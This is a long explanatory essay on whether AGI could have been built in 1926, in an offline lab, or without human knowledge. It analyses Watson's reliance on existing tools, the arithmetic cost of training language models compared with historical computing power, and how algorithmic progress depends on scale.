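# Could AGI have been built a century earlier, or offline? How far AI research depends on existing knowledge and infrastructure

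## What is the thought experiment, and what is it meant to test?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) depends on things that AI researchers did not make: computer chips, digitised text, published ideas, shared software, and a world economy that supplies them all. The thought experiment is to imagine taking these away and consider whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could still be built, meaning an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can, including AI research. Could anyone have built AGI around 1926? Could a laboratory cut off from the outside build it today? Could an AI get there if nobody gave it any human knowledge? These questions come up mostly in a debate about how fast AI could improve itself once it is good enough to do AI research.

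### Watson and its borrowed tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a single AI project might leave the world behind even though the world has more research talent, because much of that talent is busy with other things. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik replied that this depends on how much progress a given number of people can make. His example was Watson, the IBM question-answering computer that beat two human champions at the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in January 2011. He wrote that Watson took 15 people about four years, "given the existing tools of the rest of the world at that time", and that millions or even billions of other people had developed those tools. Watson was also a far smaller step than the one Bostrom had in mind.

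David Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, counts almost four years of intensive work, which supports the four-year figure that Tomasik marked with a question mark. Tomasik's figure of 15 people looks too low. Blackman (2012), in *On building IBM's Watson*, reproduces a first-person account in which a core group of 12 grew to 25, and Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013), in *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, give a figure of about two dozen. That makes the total under 100 person-years, excluding colleagues at partner universities, and Tomasik's point still easily holds.

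*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), the project's own technical account, describes much of what the team did not have to make. Watson took its answers from encyclopedias, dictionaries, newswire articles and literary works, which the team supplemented with related text from the web. It used WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Its search engines included Lucene, which other people had written, and the team prepared the text with Hadoop, free software for spreading a job over many machines. The team also relied on existing hardware. An early version needed two hours to answer one question on a single processor, and the team cut this to between three and five seconds by spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores. In three years they ran more than 5,500 experiments, averaging about 2,000 hours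 of processor time each, for a total of some 11 million hours, or about 1,250 years on one processor.

But the team could not build Watson from existing work alone. IBM already had a question-answering system that four people had developed over six years, but it got 13 percent of *Jeopardy!* clues right when the team tried it. The team then spent many months programming methods from the research literature without significantly changing the score, and ended up rebuilding nearly everything.

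A later test gives a rough idea of what the Watson team's own work added. Brown and colleagues switched off all 50 of the components that weigh the evidence for each candidate answer. Watson still answered 50.0 percent of the clues correctly, compared with 71.1 percent with them on. The remaining system still included the team's work on analysing questions and finding candidates, so the 50 percent can't be credited to the outside world alone, although the system would have had nothing to search without other people's text.

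### Four inputs, as stocks and as flows

Tomasik wanted to know how many more people a much larger leap would take. The thought experiment is instead about what the same people could have done without the tools. If no text existed in machine-readable form, they would have had to type in the encyclopedias themselves, which would have been impossible without computers.

The Watson team relied on four kinds of input. Computing hardware does the arithmetic. Recorded knowledge is whatever people have written down or otherwise stored, and an AI can use it only in machine-readable form. Research ideas and software are the methods for building AI and the programs that carry them out. The fourth input, a working economy, is easy to overlook because it supports the other three. It includes chip factories, power stations, spare parts, and the farms that feed the researchers.

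Any of these can be a stock or a flow. A stock already exists, and people can use or copy it, while a flow has to keep arriving. For an AI laboratory, the books, code and installed chips are stocks, while new chips, new measurements and new ideas from other people are flows. Stocks can also wear out. A chip that fails in a sealed laboratory stays broken unless someone inside can repair or replace it.

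The three cases remove different things:

| Input | Early case | Offline case | Blank-start case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | The calculating machines of about 1926 | The chips already installed, and no new ones | Today's, with new supplies |
| Recorded knowledge | Print and archives up to that date, with almost nothing in digital form | A stored copy of what exists, and nothing new from outside | None for the AI |
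| Research ideas and software | The science of the time, and no software in the modern sense | A stored copy, plus whatever the laboratory invents | Today's, for the builders only |
| Working economy | The industry of the time | Only what is inside the walls | Today's |

In the early case, the builders can still order parts, hire people and write to colleagues abroad, but they lack the knowledge and infrastructure that accumulated over the following century. The offline case is nearly the reverse, since the laboratory starts with nearly everything that people have learned and then receives nothing more. The two cases therefore test different things, and showing that AGI could not be built in one would not show that it could not be built in the other.

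Watson was already offline during play, because the challenge required a self-contained system with no live web search. It worked entirely from stored text. The offline case is harder because it involves building better systems in isolation, not just running a finished one. Anyone who poses it must also specify how isolated the laboratory is, since one that still gets electricity from the grid is in a very different position from one that must run its own power station.

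In the blank-start case, unlike the others, the builders keep their chips, textbooks and suppliers, and only the AI has to start without the human record. The case tests whether an AI needs that record or whether having it just makes learning much faster. The builders still give the AI some human knowledge when they choose how it learns and what counts as success, so how blank the start has to be is partly a matter of definition.

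### Where the idea comes from

The thought experiment has no known originator. Its pieces appear in different parts of the debate about self-improving AI, much of which took place on blogs. *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* (Vinding, 2017) collects sceptical pieces, mostly essays and blog posts, by more than thirty authors ("foom" is slang for an AI rapidly gaining ability). Vinding made the list partly because he knew of books by believers but none by sceptics.

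The idea that discovery depends on existing knowledge is older than that debate. In the report *Intelligent Machinery*, the mathematician Alan Turing observed that human intelligence reaches its potential only with suitable education, and he looked for a similar way to teach machines. Quotewise's *Alan Turing* attributes to him a passage saying that an isolated man "does not develop any intellectual power". According to the passage, a man has to spend his first twenty years absorbing other people's techniques and may then make a very few discoveries that he passes on, so the search for new techniques is the work of the whole human community. Turing's subject in the passage is people, but Tomasik applies the same idea to machines. He argues that a random human isolated from society probably could not work out general relativity in a lifetime, so a random human-level AGI probably could not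 either.

### How developers make a language model

Watson's builders combined more than 100 separate techniques by hand and used machine learning to weigh the results. Today's leading AI systems are instead built around a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It reads text in units called tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a page of 300 words is roughly 400 tokens. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has many billions of them.

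The parameters start out random, so the model's predictions are useless at first. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris". The model is given the first five words and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have made "Paris" more likely, and adjusts each one in that direction. In practice it does this for large batches of text at once, and continues until the model has processed trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar and facts such as the names of capitals because they improve its predictions, without anyone entering them.

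Developers call this first stage pretraining. It takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, because every token requires calculations with a large share of the parameters, often all of them. Researchers measure this arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second.

After pretraining, a model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question or finishing a task, so developers train it further with feedback. The model produces several answers, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people who compare answers or from automatic checks, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. Learning from scores is called reinforcement learning.

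The two stages use different inputs. Pretraining uses an existing stock of text that people wrote for other reasons. Human feedback is a flow that stops when the people leave, but automatic checks can continue in a locked room as long as the machines run. The finished model is also a stock, because it is a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy and run on suitable hardware.

### From AGI to takeoff

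*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* uses a stricter definition of AGI than the one above. It requires an AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, though it allows AGI to consist of many systems working together. Both definitions cover AI research, which is the part that matters for what follows.

The classic argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress becomes much faster than it was under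 human researchers. According to Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), the loop would lead to systems whose abilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good's paper with the idea that people later called the singularity.

In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) imagined that people would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton. They would educate it and teach it how it was built before asking it to design a larger and more economical successor. The machine would therefore start designing with a stock of human knowledge.

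Tomasik gives a bare mathematical sketch of the loop. Let I be the intelligence of AI systems at a given time. While people do the engineering, I grows at a constant rate c:

dI/dt = c, so that I = ct + a constant

Once AI does the engineering, the growth rate depends on how intelligent the AI already is:

dI/dt = kI, so that I = Ae^(kt)

The first equation gives linear growth, and the second gives exponential growth, with I doubling every 0.69/k years if time is measured in years. Tomasik does not trust equations this simple. He says the problems may get harder as the systems improve, and that with a small enough k, exponential growth could lag behind linear growth for a long time. The equations omit chips, libraries and other people's ideas, but c and k presumably depend on all of them. The three cases in effect test what happens to c and k without these inputs.

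Takeoff is the rise from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a local takeoff happens inside one project while the rest of the world stays behind. Writers often combine the two. Tomasik's "hard takeoff", for example, means that one computer or group of computers becomes superintelligent both rapidly and on its own. But either can happen without the other, since AI might improve very quickly in many places at once, or one project might draw ahead over decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a very fast takeoff, treats whether an intelligence explosion would be local or distributed as a separate topic.

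The thought experiment bears mainly on the local version. If AI progress needs the whole of civilisation, one system improving itself may not get far alone, though whether that follows is disputed. Relatively little work addresses the practical side. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* grants that people have written about what might limit the real-world effects of superintelligence, but says that they have mostly not done so in the sense it means, and that almost nobody is working on it now. For Tomasik, the main question is who will be in control. He writes that if control will rest mainly with the few developers of one project, altruists should try to influence them, or maybe their military or corporate leaders, and that otherwise society as a whole plays a large part in the outcome.

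## Could the computing have been done in 1926?

Training a language model is arithmetic, which people can do with a pencil. The hardware question for 1926 is therefore how long the calculations would have taken with the people and machines available then.

### How much arithmetic one model takes

A convenient example is talkie, a vintage language model, meaning one trained only on text written before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text, all intended to date from before 1931.

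To predict one token, the program uses each parameter for about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, the same convention that Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, use:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10^22 FLOP

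The only programs talkie gets right are single lines or small changes to examples it has just seen, so it is nowhere near doing AI research. Common estimates of the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a thousand times as much as for talkie. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If talkie was out of reach in 1926, AGI by the same methods was much further out of reach.

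### Richardson's hall of human computers

In the 1920s a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson thought enough of them could forecast the weather, and in 1922 he published a description of how they might do it. ThatsMaths' *Richardson's Fantastic Forecast Factory* (2016) describes the building he imagined, with an enormous central chamber whose walls formed a map of the world. According to Lynch's *An Artist's Impression of Richardson's Fantastic Forecast Factory*, Richardson dated the fantasy to 1911, so the idea of computing on this scale existed before 1926.

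Richardson estimated that 64,000 people would be needed to calculate the weather by hand as fast as it happened. He had worked out one forecast step himself during the First World War. From this he judged that 32 practised people could keep up with the weather over one pair of grid columns, and he multiplied that by 2,000 columns. *Richardson's Forecast-factory* (Lynch, 1993) finds that this covers only about half the globe, and that the whole globe would have needed 204,800 people.

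Suppose that each of the 64,000 does one operation every ten seconds, day and night, without mistakes. The hall then manages 6,400 FLOP per second, and training talkie takes

2 × 10^22 ÷ 6,400 ≈ 3 × 10^18 seconds ≈ 100 billion years

or about seven times the age of the universe.

The ten seconds per multiplication is an assumption, since Richardson's staffing figure does not include a time. Old comparisons with ENIAC, the American electronic computer completed in 1945, offer a rough check. Tom's Hardware's *ENIAC, the world's first general-purpose digital computer, turns 80 years old today* repeats a claim that a ballistics calculation took 12 hours on a hand calculator and 30 seconds on ENIAC. ENIAC did 360 multiplications a second, or at most 10,800 in 30 seconds, so the person with the calculator took at least four seconds for each. *The Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer vs.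 Previous Generations of Computers* equates one day of ENIAC's work with 300 days by hand, which implies about one multiplication per person per second. That is hard to believe for ten-digit numbers, but a language model can work with two or three digits, so ten seconds may be a bit slow.

Even with faster work or more people, the computing would have taken at least millions of years. It would still have taken ten billion years if everyone had worked ten times faster, or if each person had been given a machine as fast as the best electromechanical devices before ENIAC, which did one multiplication a second. Lynch's larger staff would have needed about 30 billion years at the original pace, and all of the roughly two billion people alive in 1926 would have needed about three million.

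### When a machine could first have done it

According to the American Physical Society, ENIAC could do 5,000 additions or 360 multiplications of ten-digit numbers a second. Half the operations in training are additions, so it would have averaged about 670 operations a second. One ENIAC would have been slower than Richardson's hall and would have needed about a trillion years for the training.

The Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1976, had a peak speed of about 160 million operations a second, close to what the whole population of 1926 could have managed with pencil and paper. At that speed, training would take four million years.

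To finish within one year, a machine has to sustain about 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Its *November 2007* (2007) list is led by IBM's BlueGene/L, which falls just short, with a measured speed of 4.8 × 10^14 and a theoretical peak of 6.0 × 10^14. TOP500's *June 2008* (2008) puts Roadrunner at Los Alamos first, with 1.03 × 10^15. OSTI's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier* dates the first run above 10^15 to 26 May 2008.

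| Who or what does the arithmetic | FLOP per second | Time to train a model of talkie's size |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson's hall (imagined, 1922) | 6,400 | 100 billion years |
| ENIAC (1945) | about 670 | 1 trillion years |
| Cray-1 (1976) | 1.6 × 10^8 | 4 million years |
| BlueGene/L (as upgraded in 2007) | 4.8 × 10^14 | 16 months |
| Roadrunner (2008) | 1.03 × 10^15 | 7½ months |
| One Nvidia B200 chip (announced 2024) | about 2.3 × 10^15 | 3½ months |

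The table mixes measured and peak speeds. Those for BlueGene/L and Roadrunner were measured on solving a large set of equations, a task that suits supercomputers well, while those for the Cray-1 and the B200 are peaks. Training usually gets perhaps 40 percent of a machine's peak, so the job would take about 14 months on Roadrunner and nearly nine months on the B200. But the TOP500 measures double-precision arithmetic, which is far more precise than a language model needs, and many processors run faster at lower precision. A date of 2008, give or take a year or two, seems fair.

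That date is for a single training run that works the first time. AI developers run many experiments before they know what to train, and the Watson team ran 5,500. The date is also for a small model, whereas Roadrunner would have needed about 600 years to train GPT-4.

### Keeping track of the numbers

Storage was another obstacle. A punched card of the mid-1920s had 45 columns, enough for eleven four-digit numbers, so the 13 billion parameters alone would have filled about 1.2 billion cards.

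A library of that size is imaginable, but training changes the numbers repeatedly. If the 64,000 people in the hall adjusted them after every two million tokens, a common interval today, they would have to rewrite all 13 billion numbers 130,000 times. At ten seconds per number, each rewrite would take more than three weeks, and the copying alone would take over 8,000 years. The workers would also have to fetch each number for whoever needed it next.

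Early electronic computers also had too little memory. Training a model of talkie's size takes around 200 gigabytes for the parameters and the running totals that go with them, but ENIAC's fast memory held only 20 ten-digit numbers, and a Cray-1 had about eight megabytes. By 2008 memory was no longer a problem. Oil IT Journal's *TOP500—Department of Energy's 'Roadrunner' breaks petaflop* lists Roadrunner with 98 terabytes of memory, hundreds of times more than necessary, and a price of $100 million.

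### How much cheaper would the methods have to be?

All of this assumes today's methods, and better ones might need less arithmetic. The hall could do about 2 × 10^12 operations in ten years, so training talkie there in that time would take a method that needs ten billion times fewer operations.

With the method unchanged, 2 × 10^12 operations are enough to train a model of 130,000 parameters on 2.6 million tokens, or about twenty books. The ratio of text to parameters is the same as talkie's, but both are 100,000 times smaller. A model that small can learn spelling and some common phrases, but not much else.

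The compute needed for training does fall quickly as methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 test results of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A ten-billion-fold reduction requires 33 halvings, which would take 22 years at that rate, or between 14 and 39 years across the interval.

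Newer estimates vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published rates from 3× to 60× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a direct comparison of individual models that gives 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, but calls the method quite unreliable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5× a year, giving most weight to the falling cost of running models rather than training them. Tadepalli notes that the sources differ by an order of magnitude.

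Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses that training efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He says in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this guess could easily change from day to day. Developers often do not publish how much compute they used, so the estimates rest on few models. The estimates also tend to assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at a given time, which is clearly false. Ho accepts that correcting for this could make his earlier growth rate up to nine times slower.

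Patel and Han avoided some of these problems by training small models themselves. They combined training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and found a joint gain of only 1.57 times a year. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, and they warn that some improvements may help only in bigger models.

| Source of the rate | Saving per year | Years to reach ten billion times |
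|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 51 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 25 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 22 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 10 |
| *The Closing Window*, top of the range | 60 times | 6 |

Much of the measured saving from better methods seems to appear only when people use a lot of compute. This is the best reason to doubt that a few decades of clever work on methods could have replaced a century of progress in hardware.

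In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested where the savings came from. They took a modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, replaced its improvements with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed. They also compared it with an LSTM, the leading type of language network before transformers. At around 10^15 FLOP, everything they tested reduced the compute needed by a total factor of about 8. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested still left the total under 100, whereas Ho and colleagues' rate implies a factor of 22,000 over the same years.

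The saving is smaller at smaller scales, because the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues projected a 3,360-fold saving at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, close to talkie's budget. At 10^16 FLOP, the saving might be only 20-fold. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, that is about 1.3 times a year, and at that rate a ten-billion-fold saving would take about 85 years. The hall's entire ten-year budget is thousands of times smaller than 10^16 FLOP.

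Their projection is bold because, as Epoch AI points out, it extrapolates from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. It also leaves out any gains from better training text, which Gundlach and colleagues say may be one reason their total falls short of 22,000. But even if the exact figures are wrong, the saving clearly grew with compute within the range they tested.

Some other ways of reducing compute were also unavailable in 1926. Distillation, a popular method, trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the ability of the larger BERT for 3 percent of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, and in 1926 there was no large model to learn from. In Patel and Han's experiment, better training text produced a 12-fold gain, compared with 3.7-fold from better recipes, but the better text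 came mostly from filtering enormous collections of web pages.

The improvements would also have been hard to find. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method that works very well in large models may look unimpressive in small ones, so researchers short of compute could easily discard it. The people in the hall would have had to choose methods without ever testing them in large models.

The published rates give very little reason to expect a method that needs ten billion times less computing, but none of this proves that one is impossible. Somebody might find a method that works well in tiny models and is unrelated to transformers.

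### Running a mind by hand

The hall might have done better at running an already trained model, which takes much less computation than training one. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 26 billion for a model of talkie's size. At 47 days per token, the hall would need about three and a half years to produce a twenty-word reply.

Matching a human mind would probably take much more computing. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much would be needed to do what the brain does. One of his methods is to count signals. The brain has perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith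 thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 percent.

At 10^15, one second of thought would take the hall about 5,000 years. It would take 50 years at the low end of Carlsmith's range and 500,000 at the high end. Some researchers, including Steven Byrnes, expect AGI to need far less compute than today's leading models use, but even the low end of Carlsmith's range would be impractical to compute by hand.

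A mind also has to learn before it is useful. Twenty years of experience at 10^15 FLOP per second add up to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, thirty times the compute used to train talkie.

### Why nobody could simply have built the machine sooner

A rich and determined government might have built something like ENIAC in 1926. Vacuum tubes were already on sale for radios, and the circuit that lets a pair of them store a single digit dated from 1918. Part of what was missing was a reason to build it. U.S. Army Ordnance's *The ENIAC* (1961) traces the machine to the Second World War, when the Army urgently needed firing and bombing tables.

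But building ENIAC early would not have been nearly enough. Training talkie in a year would take about a trillion ENIACs. Each had some 18,000 tubes and drew about 150 kilowatts, so together they would have used most of the power in the sunlight that reaches the Earth. One B200 does more computing than all of them combined and draws about one kilowatt. No amount of money could have closed that gap with tubes. The group would have needed chips with billions of transistors each.

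In October 1926 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied for an American patent on a device that resembles a modern transistor. There is no good evidence that he ever got one to work, and nobody could yet make pure enough materials. Bell Labs built the first working transistor in 1947, and the first chips followed about a decade later.

A modern AI chip starts as quartz. Refiners heat it with carbon in an electric furnace to get silicon that is about 99 percent pure. Chip makers need about 99.999999999 percent, so chemical plants turn the silicon into a compound that they can distil, then turn the purified compound back into solid silicon. Other firms melt this silicon, slowly pull a single large crystal out of the melt and slice it into wafers. The crystal-pulling technique, at least, was available in 1926, since Jan Czochralski had come across it in 1916.

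The next step is lithography, or printing with light. The factory coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it and etches away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. It repeats this, with other treatments in between, for dozens of layers over about three months. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. Inside the machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into a plasma that emits the light. Glass and air would absorb this light, so mirrors direct it through a vacuum. Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors, another German firm, Trumpf, makes the laser, and thousands of other suppliers provide the remaining parts.

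Much of this equipment itself contains chips. Engineers also design new chips with software that runs on older ones, because nobody could lay out the B200's 208 billion transistors by hand. A group starting in 1926 would have had to build many generations of cruder machines, each good enough to help make the next. From ENIAC to Roadrunner, the speed of the fastest computers doubled about 40 times in 62 years, or roughly every 18 months. More money and a clear goal might have sped this up, though it is hard to say by how much.

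Customers with other uses for computers paid for much of the growth in computing power. Roadrunner belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory, but its main processors were advanced versions of the one in Sony's PlayStation 3. A group working alone towards AGI would have had no games console sales to help fund its processors.

Deloitte, the consulting firm, estimated in 2022 that more than two million people worldwide worked directly in semiconductors. A project that made only AI chips would need far fewer of these workers, because most of them make chips for cars, phones and washing machines. But it would also need people to mine the quartz, run the power stations and make the chemicals, most of whom the estimate leaves out.

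Counting indirect jobs doesn't fix this. In a 2021 report supporting the case for public subsidies, the American industry's trade association counted 277,000 direct jobs in the United States and said that each supported 5.7 others, including jobs in the shops and restaurants where chip workers spend their wages. Both figures also measure employment at the industry's present size, not the smallest number of people who could keep it going, let alone create it from nothing.

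In a 2010 blog post about space colonies, the novelist Charles Stross guessed that the minimum population needed to maintain the current level of technology was somewhere between 100 million and a billion. His guess covers the whole of industrial civilisation, not just chips. The world of 1926 had about two billion people, enough even by Stross's upper figure, but they lacked the tools and any clear idea of what to build.

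## Could the key ideas have been found earlier?

A team in 1926 would have lacked the ideas behind language models as well as the machines to run them. The ideas were missing mainly because nobody had grounds to think the necessary mathematics would work, and much less because the mathematics did not exist yet.

### The mathematics was mostly there

The main ingredients of a modern language model appeared over 170 years:

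| Date | Idea | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Gradient descent (Augustin-Louis Cauchy) | Improves a set of adjustable numbers by repeatedly moving each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error |
| 1913 | Statistical prediction of text (Andrey Markov) | Estimates what comes next in a text from what came just before |
| 1943 | Artificial neuron (Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts) | Adds up its inputs and switches on if the total is high enough |
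| 1958 | Perceptron (Frank Rosenblatt) | Learns from examples by changing how much each input counts |
| 1970s to 1986 | Backpropagation (several inventors) | Works out how each parameter in a network of many layers contributed to the error |
| 2017 | Transformer (eight researchers, mostly at Google) | Lets a model weigh all the earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, and learn from a whole passage at once |

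Only the first two predate 1926. Markov worked by hand on 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. He found that the next letter was a vowel about 13 percent of the time after a vowel and about 66 percent of the time after a consonant. Those two numbers are the parameters of a tiny language model, compared with talkie's 13 billion.

The artificial neuron needs only multiplication and addition, and the perceptron might even have been buildable in 1926. *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) describes its adjustable weights as motorised potentiometers, which are variable resistors like the volume knob on a radio. Motors, variable resistors and light-sensitive cells all existed by 1926. But The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, argues that to show something could have come much earlier, one has to examine every part, material and manufacturing process and rule each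 out as the obstacle, and these three components are far from a complete list.

A perceptron has only one layer of adjustable weights, so there are rules it cannot learn, such as switching on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can learn this rule, but it is hard to tell which of their weights caused a mistake. Backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate the effect of each weight. Mathematicians had known the chain rule since the seventeenth century.

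*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation to 1963 and lists two reinventions, in 1976 and 1988, though the paper that made it popular came out in 1986. So several people found it independently within about 25 years, all after there were computers to run it on. This suggests that mathematicians in 1926 could have found the method but had no use for it.

The transformer also uses old mathematics. It mostly multiplies tables of numbers, and its formula for turning scores into proportions comes from nineteenth-century physics. A good mathematician in 1926 could have checked every step, but would have had no reason to think the calculation was worth doing.

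### A visit to 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to find out how much modern ideas would have helped earlier researchers. He rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The original network may have been the first one trained end to end with backpropagation to be put to practical use.

Karpathy kept the 1989 design of 9,760 parameters and trained it on the same number of images, 7,291, at 16 by 16 pixels. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank similar ones from a later collection, and he had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left out. The original network misclassified 102 of 2,007 test digits, and his copy misclassified 82. Training took 90 seconds on his laptop, compared with three days on a 1989 workstation.

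He then added modern methods one after another without enlarging the network:

| Version | Test digits misread, out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 |
| With a modern measure of error | 87 |
| With a modern method of adjusting the parameters as well | 72 |
| With randomly shifted copies of the images, and longer training | 43 |
| With random parts of the network switched off during training, and a simpler neuron | 32 |
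| With 50,000 training images instead of 7,291 | 24 |

The new methods alone cut the errors by about 60 percent, but they would have lengthened the 1989 training from three days to almost twelve. Training the rebuilt network on more images, without the new methods, reduced its errors from 82 to 54.

After that, he found no more easy improvements. He tried a very small transformer for images, but it could not match the 1989 design. Several other modern inventions matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that even with 33 years of hindsight, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

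The network was small enough that Richardson's imaginary hall of human computers could have trained it. Each image takes about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions, training triples that, and the network saw 167,693 images in all, counting repeats:

6 × 64,000 × 167,693 ≈ 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP

At 6,400 FLOP per second, that would take just under four months, ignoring the time needed to pass the numbers around. So with the right instructions, people in 1926 could in principle have shown that a network can learn to read digits. All 64,000 people would then have needed 20 seconds to read each digit with the trained network, far longer than one person needs to read it by eye.

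Probably no one would have funded this, or concluded from it that a network a million times larger would hold a conversation. Even in 1989, when a neural network could already read digits, most AI researchers were not convinced that neural networks were the right approach.

### Ideas that look unimpressive on small machines

A small experiment can also be misleading about which ideas are good. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the biggest savings grow with compute comes from training two families of small models, modern transformers and the older LSTMs. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs were of similar size. All of them learned from the same collection of web text, and the researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, separately for each family. They then fitted a curve to show how prediction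 error falls as compute C rises:

error above the unavoidable minimum = A × C^(−α)

Gundlach and colleagues found that α was 0.093 for the transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs. Ten times more compute therefore removes about 19 percent of the transformer's avoidable error, but only 14 percent of the LSTM's. The difference is small for one tenfold increase but compounds with each further one.

With the published values of A (86.2 for the transformer and 39.7 for the LSTM), the two curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP, and the LSTM does better below that. Richardson's hall could do only 2 × 10^12 FLOP in ten years, so its staff would probably have found the transformer slightly worse than the LSTM it later replaced. The crossing is at the very bottom of the tested range, and rounding in the exponents could move it by a factor of about three, but the transformer's advantage would almost certainly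 not have been visible.

On a logarithmic scale, two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold saving that Gundlach and colleagues project for large models. Switching from LSTMs to transformers saves a factor of 352, and correcting how developers split their compute between more parameters and more text saves another factor of 3.7. Everything else combined saves a factor of 2.6. These figures are rough. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to about 36,000.

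The rule behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model is simple, little more than a ratio of text to parameters, yet some of the best-funded laboratories in the world missed it for two years. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule that led developers to build models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and DeepMind researchers corrected it with Chinchilla in 2022. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that the two rules are about equally efficient at 10^20 FLOP, but that the newer one is at least ten times more efficient for the largest models. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the mistake lasted so long because it hardly mattered until training runs became huge, and because finding it meant paying for many big runs.

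Later work supports part of this picture. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han found that changes to model design saved little compute in their small models. They suggest that these changes mainly helped by making large training runs possible, because they kept training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Forethought argues that Gundlach and colleagues even understate the effect of scale, because they counted a fixed twofold saving for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. One other study estimates a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another estimates a 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the saving grows with compute.

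Better training text is the main exception. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from it appeared in small models, so researchers with small computers could have noticed it. Epoch AI also points out that AI kept improving during a recent year when training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Some estimates cannot show whether the gain from better methods depends on scale, because they assume the answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, treats the gain as the same at every scale in its main method and leaves the alternative for future work.

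If the effect is real, faster computers also make good ideas easier to find. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Someone who then built a very bad one might get a 100-fold improvement over the LSTM, instead of the 1,000-fold improvement from a good one, and would almost certainly notice. In 1926, even a perfect transformer design would have seemed useless because there was no computer to run it on.

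### Sixty programmers for fifty years

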